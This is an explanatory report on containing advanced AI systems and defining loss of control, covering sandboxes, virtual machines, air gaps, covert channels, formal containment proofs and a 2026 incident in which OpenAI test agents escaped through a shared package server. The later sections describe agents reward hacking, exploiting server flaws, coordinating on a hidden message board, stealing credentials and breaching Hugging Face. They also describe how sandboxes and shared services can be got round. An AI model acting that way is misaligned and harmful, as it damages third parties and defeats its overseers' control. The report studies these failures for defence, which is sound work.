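# Containing Advanced AI Systems, and Whether Loss of Control Is a National Security Concern

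## What containment and loss of control mean

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and affect, so that it does little harm even if its aims turn out to be wrong. Developers contain a system by running it on computers with few or no outside connections, restricting what it can send out, guarding the files that make it up and keeping a reliable way to switch it off. Governments can require some of these measures by law, and can agree with one another not to build certain systems at all. Containment is meant to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

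Engineers have confined untrusted computer programs since the 1970s, but confining AI was mostly a concern for theorists until 2026, when developers disclosed that AI systems had escaped their test environments.

### Models, agents and sandboxes

The object to contain is a model, a program that takes in text or other data and produces more of it in response. A developer trains a model by adjusting numbers called weights, often many billions of them, until the output is good enough. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

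A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that acts on that output. The software gives the model a task and some tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times over several hours with nobody monitoring it. Containment is possible because the agent can affect the world only through that software and the machine it runs on. If the software offers no way to send email, the agent cannot send email, whatever its aims, unless it gains access to another machine that can.

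A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. A company measuring how well its model can hack will put the agent in a sandbox with a few dummy servers to attack. The strictest isolation is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all outside networks. An escape happens when an AI system reaches computers or networks that its sandbox should have kept it from. A system can escape without anything like a wish for freedom. Models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route the task's designers did not intend, and the easiest such route may lead out of the sandbox. In July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026), two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company's platform to cheat on the test.

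Developers also use their models inside the company to write code and run experiments, often before releasing them and sometimes without ever releasing them. This practice, called internal deployment, can put agents on the same networks as the company's research, its monitoring software and possibly the model weights. Developers therefore need to think about containment before the launch date.

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. A criminal who sets an agent on a hospital's network may have it perfectly under control. (One can lead to the other, of course: a thief who steals weights has broken containment and may go on to misuse the model.)

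### Containment and alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Containment limits the damage if alignment fails, so it is useful even for a system believed to be aligned.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, make almost the same distinction in different terms. They call a system's capabilities and propensities intrinsic. The extrinsic factors are its deployment context (where people use the system and what for), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it is allowed to do with those means). For example, a browser is an affordance, and authority to buy things through it is a permission.

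Stix and colleagues recommend working on extrinsic factors for now, because researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. That seems right, since an engineer can list an agent's network connections, but nobody can yet determine its aims from its weights with similar confidence. However, extrinsic limits depend on the people who set them, and Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access.

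### Confining a system and restraining a technology

Writers on AI use the word "containment" in two senses. The narrow sense is confining a single system. In a 2012 paper, *Leakproofing the Singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described the problem as keeping an AI system in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside without permission, through either ordinary or hidden channels. James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy took this further in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as people across most mental work. They wanted a container in which researchers could safely test a system whose abilities and motives are still unknown, since a capable system might have reasons to tamper with the test, copy itself elsewhere or talk its operators into something dangerous.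 Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) offered advice to people who write sandboxing software. In these papers, researchers contain a system to learn whether it is safe to use.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, gave the word a much broader meaning. In his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), containment is a society's ability to monitor, restrain and if necessary shut down a whole technology, by legal and cultural means as well as technical ones. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that he was urging government to license powerful AI systems when the book came out. The article also noted that the word was once the byword for the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, and that people now hear it mostly in connection with nuclear power. The nuclear association fits the narrower sense quite well,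 because a reactor building confines one hazard on one site, and the Cold War association fits Suleyman's, because that policy tried to restrain an entire rival for decades.

A society can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. A perfect air gap in one laboratory does not contain systems in other laboratories, and a licence does not stop a program from opening a network connection. The two also affect each other. If careful companies slow down to build good boxes and careless ones do not, the careless ones may get ahead, and the systems that most need boxes would then lack them.

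### The case for containment first

Suleyman has since applied the word to individual systems too, and holds that containing them comes before aligning them. He began to develop this view in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay on AI that goes far beyond human performance. In it he asks how people will contain, "let alone align", a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He defines containing as securing and controlling the system, and aligning as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. The phrase "let alone" suggests that he already thought of alignment as the harder and later task. Because such a system could keep improving itself, he adds, people would have to contain and align it constantly and indefinitely, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer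 about how to do this.

Suleyman proposes that Microsoft build systems for particular domains, with real restrictions on their autonomy, which he expects to be easier to contain. His main example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85 per cent of the case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, where human doctors reach about 20 per cent at best. Such a system needs little more than medical records and test results, so its developers can deny it access to other things. He concedes that competition works against this approach, since less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely.

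He went further a month later, when Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) quoted him promising that Microsoft would not continue developing a system with the potential to "run away from us". In January 2026, according to the news site LatestLY, he warned that the drive towards highly autonomous systems could blur the distinction between control and cooperation, and he put safety and containment ahead of full alignment.

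A cooperative system does what people ask because it is disposed to, while a controlled one stays within limits whatever its disposition. Developers cannot yet verify a system's disposition. If they get it wrong and have no other way to control the system, they may not get a second attempt. Containing a system with bad aims gives them time to find the fault and retrain it.

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The 37-page document is due to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) notes that the draft names "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligent AI as one of the greatest challenges humanity has faced. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its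 AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that a Microsoft model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that humans can understand and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. This last rule responds to the worry that a model will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, adds that the code outranks users' preferences and any particular task. The code also forbids models to use deception, collusion or other means to prevent authorised people from reliably directing, modifying or shutting them down.

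These rules for a model's conduct are a form of alignment, because they work only if training makes the model follow them. Containment would be a shutdown mechanism that works even when the model resists it. The draft is therefore weaker evidence of a containment-first policy than its language suggests. It does apply alignment in the right place, though, because a model that leaves its controls alone is much easier to contain than one that tries to undermine them.

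Other writers see alignment as the main task and containment as a way to buy time for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that limits on what a system can do are temporary help at best, and that unless people mean to keep a superintelligence shut in forever, they will have to get its motives right. A box that lets nothing out is useless, so its owners will always want to open it a little, and the system inside may grow more capable while the box stays the same. Suleyman's own point that containment must continue in perpetuity can support this view, since human institutions have kept up so few things for that long. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) applies the same reasoning to the technology as a whole, arguing that if there is a path to survival, it probably runs through international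 cooperation to restrict AI that can outthink people "until alignment technology catches up".

Containment would still be useful even if alignment were solved. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which are faults unrelated to a system's aims, and argue that these might still occur occasionally in a perfectly aligned system because nobody can rule them out in advance. Developers can hardly avoid starting with containment, because they have to test a system of unknown aims somewhere. The remaining dispute is over whether containment could also be the permanent arrangement for a system far more capable than its keepers, and Bostrom's doubt about that still stands.

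### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control has no agreed definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, applies the term when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

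Stix and colleagues use a real case to show how much the two definitions differ. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database (the live one the business runs on) after explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU wording, because the users could not reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report's wording, because regaining control was simple. A model that cheats on a test might also count under the EU wording.

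Other definitions widen the range further. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which, read literally, would cover many ordinary software faults. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy report, describes a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Researchers also disagree about how intelligent a system must be. Some tie loss of control to machines smarter than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Usage in older industries doesn't settle the definition, because the phrase can mean a skid in road safety and a missing radioactive source in the nuclear industry.

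Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will cause false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control, and make early warnings harder to recognise. Testing whether people can readily stop or correct the system reduces both problems. This test excludes the deleted database but includes a system that people eventually stop after weeks of trying.

### Three grades

Stix and colleagues propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate their monetary cost, and rated each on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system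 from doing more and halting what it has already set in motion.

They sort events into three grades:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The deleted database would belong here.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. One scenario in the literature has AI causing electricity blackouts that start in the United States.
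- Strict loss of control covers events of maximal severity that are also permanent. The example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues based the line between deviation and bounded loss of control on the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, led by the US Department of Homeland Security. The assessment set the economic losses that make an incident a national-level event. They adopted its threshold for a cyberattack on data, which was $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. They could have chosen a much lower one, since the assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that damaged a power station could therefore count as a national-level event under the assessment and still rank as a deviation.

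The numbers behind the grades deserve some caution. Stix and colleagues used economic cost to measure severity and, for want of better data, used the same cost figure again for persistence. Their scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, which puts the $1.4 billion line at 62. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores about 71, so none of them is a deviation, and four end in extinction. The lowest grade is therefore based on events that have happened, while the two higher grades are based on imagined scenarios. A count of past incidents cannot settle how likely the higher grades are, but that is no reason to dismiss them, since planners also prepare for wars that have not happened.

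Using one figure for both scales also obscures a case that matters for containment. Suppose an AI system copied itself to servers that nobody could find and then did nothing costly. Its persistence would be very high, but its cost would be close to zero, so it would be graded as a deviation, like the deleted database. Few security services would agree with that grade. Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their own affairs, also has no clear place, because Stix and colleagues left it out as too uncertain. They present the boundaries as approximate, and the grades are most useful as vocabulary.

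Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the study, recommends that governments set different legal duties for each grade of loss of control, because treating all grades alike invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones. It also warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which a single fault could set off a bounded or strict loss of control.

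These definitions raise two questions for the rest of this report. The first is whether containment can hold as AI systems get better at escaping and companies have reasons to loosen it. The second is whether a failure of containment threatens states or only the companies whose systems escape. The severity of the harm does not always depend on whether an agent escapes. An escaped agent may do almost no harm, while one that stays within its authorised network may do grave damage if that network runs a country's electricity.

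## Isolating an AI system from networks and other computers

### The confinement problem

Isolation is the oldest part of containment, and its basic difficulty was known before any AI system needed isolating. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no evidence.

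A program can leak data in obvious ways, such as by writing a file that its owner can read later or sending a message to another program. Lampson also described less obvious leaks. If the program sends its owner a bill, the amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data. If the operating system stops two programs from opening the same file at once, one can signal to the other by opening and closing it. A program can even signal by working the machine harder at certain moments, because a second program can detect the change in speed. Lampson called a path like this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for carrying information. The signal may be very faint, but a message will get through with a suitable code and enough time.

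The simplest remedy is total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as "quite impractical", since almost everything a program does involves the operating system. A more workable rule requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trustworthy or confined too. To hide signals in a covert channel, the operating system can slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity. This may be very inefficient, so Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead for customers who could tolerate some leakage. The same idea underlies limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. Lampson thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

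### From leaking programs to AI systems

Lampson's program has an accomplice outside to receive its signals, but an AI system in a sandbox may have none, and then a faint covert channel does little harm. The greater danger is that the system takes over the machine it runs on. *The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock and colleagues, gives the example of a system trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A capable system might use such a bug to raise its score, look for more flaws in the software that runs the game, and end up on the underlying server, still pursuing only a higher score. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 did so for much the same reason, to cheat on a test.

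Babcock and colleagues want a container for AI to stop leaks and also to protect the logs, so that researchers see what the system really did. They also want tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down if it behaves abnormally and that the system cannot remove or study in detail. Researchers should be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and run several experiments at once without any communication between them. In 2016, no available software met all these requirements.

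Whether developers will use a containment measure depends on how much it burdens them. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it is about as much trouble as a software library, as firewalls and virtual machines are. A medium measure noticeably slows the work, and a heavy one severely limits what the system is good for, such as letting it answer only a few yes-or-no questions. They predict that developers in a race will reject heavy measures, because anyone who adopted them would fall behind, but that responsible developers might accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. They also advise combining different kinds of mechanism, since two of the same kind tend to have the same weaknesses.

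### Process and container limits

A program normally accesses files, networks and other programs through requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The least resource-intensive way to isolate a program is to have the kernel reject some of these requests. Linux can block whole types of request, restrict a program to certain folders, or show it only part of the machine. A container applies limits like these to an application and packages it with the software it needs. NIST (2017), the American standards agency, describes containers as a form of operating-system virtualization.

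These limits stop an agent from reading files outside its working folder, interfering with other programs or opening network connections that its task does not require. They take little time or effort to apply. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining single processes on Linux, aims to start each one in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. Containers take more setup, which can be excessive for a command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Even so, anecdotal evidence reported in *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for Apple computers, suggests that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox.

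All of these limits depend on the kernel, which every container on a machine shares. A single flaw in it can be enough for an escape, according to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite one such flaw in Linux, Copy Fail, which let a program gain higher privileges and went undisclosed for nearly a decade. One remedy is gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, so that fewer requests reach the real kernel. It slows down programs that make many requests, and some software-building tools have trouble running on it.

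### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs it on the real hardware and keeps it separate from other virtual machines. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only the simulated computer. It would need to exploit another flaw, in the hypervisor or the devices the hypervisor simulates, to get outside it.

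Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but small ones now start in a few hundred milliseconds or less. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every job a new one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one reused across users can carry contamination between them. Lampson similarly required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. This is less convenient for developers, because an agent on a long project has to save its work outside the sandbox, and that storage needs protection too.

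In some designs the hypervisor is much smaller than a full operating system, which leaves less room for mistakes, but it can still have flaws. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for their 2017 guidelines and found a critical vulnerability from the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they checked. They expected people to find and fix the flaws that people can find, but saw no reason to think that any of these products would contain an AI smarter than people.

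### Credentials and outbound traffic

An agent can also do harm without breaking out, by using passwords and keys that its operators gave it. The usual safeguard is least privilege, one of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out in 1975. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* defines it as running every program with as few privileges as possible. An agent that only has to read a database, for example, should not hold a password that lets it delete records.

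Developers can go further and keep the password out of the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request to an approved address, a proxy (a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic) swaps the placeholder for the real password. The proxy also removes the password from any reply, so an agent that took over its entire virtual machine would still not find it there. However, the agent could still make any request the password allows, so the safeguard depends on the proxy and on someone having chosen the permissions well. If the permissions are tight, the agent also gets stuck whenever a task needs something nobody foresaw.

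The same proxy can filter outbound traffic, usually with an allowlist, a list of the only addresses an agent may contact. Some filters let an agent read a page but not post to it. An allowlist stops an agent from sending data to arbitrary servers or fetching tools from them, but it also rules out open-ended web research, which is much of what people want agents for. It fails if a listed address can relay traffic elsewhere. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that a sandbox protects fully only if every relevant effect goes through it, so one unfiltered channel or one helper program outside the sandbox can defeat its protection.

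### Separate hardware

In an ordinary sandbox, only software on the same host separates the agent from its supervisor, the program that enforces the rules. An agent that takes over the host can switch off the rules and rewrite the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent and the supervisor in two virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Every request for a file or a connection goes to the supervisor's machine, which checks it against the user's policy, supplies any password and records the request. The policy therefore still applies even if the agent controls its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. If the agent also takes over the supervisor, the design no longer enforces anything, but investigators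 can still detect changes to log entries that the supervisor had already registered with an outside ledger.

On a test board, file access and short network messages slowed by less than 15 per cent, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect these slowdowns to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The design is for Arm processors, which the board only approximated, and a version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

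The user has to trust the processor, its built-in software and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine. This is less to trust than a whole host system, but any of it could contain mistakes. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and the misuse of services that the policy permits from the threats they consider. They also concede that an agent working with a malicious host could still signal through timing or by competing for shared parts of the machine. Lampson's last example of a leak, from 1973, worked the same way.

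### Air gaps

An air gap prevents an agent from reaching the internet, even if it finds flaws in the software, and prevents outsiders from reaching the agent remotely. But staff have to carry software and data in by hand, and the agent cannot do work that needs a live connection.

Isolation depends a good deal on people. Babcock and colleagues note that developers may create unofficial connections to get around a technical problem. A computer also gives off faint radio signals, which a program can vary by changing its calculations and could use to send data out. Shielding against this exists, but militaries are its main users.

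An air gap does not stop a system from tampering with the test, the logs or the hardware on its own side. A large AI system also runs on many linked computers, and the graphics processors that do most of its calculations need drivers with deep access to the machine. So an air-gapped laboratory needs other layers of isolation inside it. Physical isolation works best for short, dangerous tests on a system that needs nothing from outside, and is poorly suited to everyday work.

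### Why sandboxes have openings

The philosopher David Chalmers shared Bostrom's doubt about sealed boxes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as writing that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". A coding agent, for example, needs data, tools and packages, which are ready-made software that programmers use to build their own. If the model runs on other computers, as it often does, the sandbox also needs a connection to it. A developer who cuts off all of these learns very little about what the agent can do.

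OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes a reasonable attempt to give AI agents limited network access. Each run had its own container. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others could browse within limits or install packages. The containers downloaded packages from an internal server instead of public package sites, which reduced their contact with the outside and made the supply of packages more reliable. But the server, which could reach the internet and which many sandboxes used with the same credential, became the agents' main way out.

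Saltzer and Schroeder's principles also cover this weakness. Their principle of least common mechanism, as Cryptosmith states it, is that users should share parts of a system only when absolutely necessary, because a shared part "may provide unintended communication paths". Agents in two sandboxes with no direct connection can still communicate if both can write to the same server, since one can leave a file there for the other to read. Removing write access helps, although Lampson's example of the locked file shows that a program can sometimes signal just by reading. Under Lampson's rule about calling other programs, the package server had to be either trustworthy or confined, but it was neither.

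Developers could give every sandbox its own copy of the packages, which would take more storage and upkeep. OpenAI instead chose to isolate, restrict or replace the shared services. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of computers. High-risk runs may use stored copies of internet material where a task needs them, but they get no direct or indirect internet access. OpenAI designed the new system assuming that an attack could compromise any single run, service or computer.

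In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) use "blast radius" to mean how far the damage from a compromised agent can spread. They say isolation determines the blast radius, but warn that weakness in one safeguard can undermine strength in another. An organisation will underestimate the blast radius if it counts its sandboxes but overlooks what they share.

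### How small risks add up

Two calculations show why a sandbox that seems very safe may not be safe enough. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real sandbox.

Suppose that each run of an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an escape, and that the runs do not affect one another. If p is the chance per run and N the number of runs, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − p)^N

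With p = 0.0001 and N = 20,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 86 per cent. Even 7,000 runs would make an escape slightly more likely than not. To keep the risk over all 20,000 runs to 1 per cent, the developer would need a sandbox that fails about once in 2 million runs, which is about 200 times less often than assumed here. A few thousand runs without an escape are not enough to establish a failure rate that low.

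Adding barriers looks like the answer. Suppose that an agent must get through three, and that each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. But if all three rest on the same component, and fail exactly when it does, they fail together 1 time in 100 and the extra barriers have added nothing. Most real cases lie in between. If the shared component accounts for only a hundredth of each barrier's failures, the three still fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times more often than the independent figure. Three separate restrictions that all depend on one Linux kernel can look like three barriers on a diagram and behave much more like one. This is the practical reason for combining different kinds of mechanism, as Babcock and colleagues advise.

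OpenAI warns that agents can now "share discoveries" and build on one another's progress, which makes an escape more likely. Suppose that an escape takes three separate discoveries, and that a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each. A run working alone has a 1 in a billion chance of making all three, so a batch of 20,000 isolated runs has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing an escape. If every run can leave notes for the others, the 20,000 runs will make each discovery about 20 times on average, and some later run will almost certainly have all three.

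Once one agent finds a flaw and tells the others, all of them can exploit it until somebody fixes it, so testing agents one at a time will not reveal the risk. Closing the channels between sandboxes may do more for safety than strengthening each sandbox. A run in which an agent gets through one barrier should count as a serious warning, even if the agent does not escape.

### Proving that a container holds

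Testing a sandbox shows only that it withstood the attacks testers tried. Moon and Varshney set out to prove mathematically that a container enforces its rules whatever the model inside does. They work on the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions. Their proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary choices from a fixed list of action types, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. This matters because no method can predict the behaviour of every possible program.

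Write s for the state of the framework before an action, a for the action the model chooses, e for the outside effect that the framework then produces, and s′ for the state afterwards. A policy Π says which combinations are allowed. Moon and Varshney prove that

Π(s, a, e, s′) holds at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.

The proof first shows that a simplified version of the framework satisfies the policy whatever actions it receives. It then shows that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a corresponding effect. Because the two versions start in matching states, they stay matched at every later step, so the detailed version satisfies the policy too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies the proof and translates the checked program into Python.

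Moon and Varshney's test case is PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, to which they gave four types of action. The policy lets an agent read files only in its workspace and use only approved tools, and it limits the number of steps. Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Claude models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs. In one comparison, the model writing the safety policy could see the framework's code. The template it had to fill in did not fit, so it left blank a field that the policy was supposed to check. This made that part of the policy trivially true. The proof was correct and passed every test, but the rule no longer restricted anything.

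The result depends on effect exclusivity, the condition that everything the agent does to the outside world must go through the framework's list of actions. It also depends on people having written the right policy. The proof does not cover flaws in the Python software, the kernel or the hardware, or timing and other side channels. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on training, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the listed actions, but a more capable model may be better at finding a way around the list, and the proof assumes that there isn't one. They recommend also using a sandbox to contain the effects of flaws beneath the framework.

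Verified containment also makes a system less useful. If one of the listed actions is "run any command", the proof guarantees almost nothing, because a command can do whatever the underlying machine permits. Coding agents usually need that action. Verified containment is therefore much better suited to narrow systems with a short list of permitted actions, such as the medical systems that Suleyman favours, than to general-purpose agents. Moon and Varshney have yet to try it on a framework with dozens of action types.

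*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes another formal approach, in which a gatekeeper decides which of an agent's requests to carry out and the agent can prepare proofs to support them. This approach also assumes that the agent cannot affect the protected system in any other way, whether through files, network connections or shared memory. The standard way to meet that assumption is to run the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no network route, except to the model's provider where the rules allow it, so the guarantee depends on the security of that sandbox.

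## The escapes from test environments in 2026

### Early signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had been misusing the package server, a product called Artifactory, for months before they escaped through it in July 2026. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a file there on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required documents it could not download. It tried and failed to trick the server into fetching them, and accidentally left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, agents that found such notes began to leave their own.

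The agents could use this message board without hacking, because their shared password let them write to the server. But by 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and going online without permission. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

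A month later, agents taking a test called ExploitGym went further. Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag. On 26 June these agents gained administrator rights over the package server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found agents using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued. This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent what followed, since its responders had found the message board and the weak point 11 days before the escape.

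Traffic from the agents knocked the server out late on 4 July. The next day investigators discovered that agents had administrator-level control of it. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, or what it meant that the agents were communicating. Security testing resumed on 7 July.

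### From the escape to the shutdown

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Later that day they built a new message board on the rebuilt server, this time using folder names as messages. On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine containing its sandbox, then got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting the package server again. Agents also took over a cloud sandbox that an unrelated customer was renting from the company Modal, which gave them freer internet access.

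Several agents had inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material relevant to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found access credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own credentials. By that afternoon agents were running commands on those servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The intrusion ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

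Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

An alert on 19 July about a different attack led OpenAI to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. In that attack, agents entered OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

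The agent behind most of the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models and locked away the weights. It stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. OpenAI could stop the agents fairly easily once it understood what was happening, but detecting the escape took 11 days.

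### How the agents worked together

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with its filters against hacking switched off.

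The agents divided up the work. One with a large budget of computing time sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed codewords for pausing or vetoing an action, and by 13 July at least 19 of them had published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. When other agents were close to the end of their budgets, some agents recruited them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit hesitated because it still had plenty of budget left, but then concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

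It is hard to say how much this organisation helped. METR thinks that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but they also duplicated work, raised false alarms and sometimes clashed. The attack on Hugging Face shows the benefit most clearly. After one agent found how to make the servers reveal credentials and another posted a working copy of the method, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

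### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking on tasks that the agents could not do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 have never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks are 22 per cent of the test but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could work on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board.

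ExploitGym's creators estimate that an even larger share of the target programs, 30 to 40 per cent, is impossible to exploit in the intended way. That looks inconsistent with models having solved 78 per cent of the tasks under OpenAI's scoring. The explanation may be that the scoring did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so an agent could pass a task that could not be solved as intended by finding another route.

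OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to copy. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, so most of them had no need to steal it. They held back from submitting the calculated flags because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not checking the transcripts for this, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

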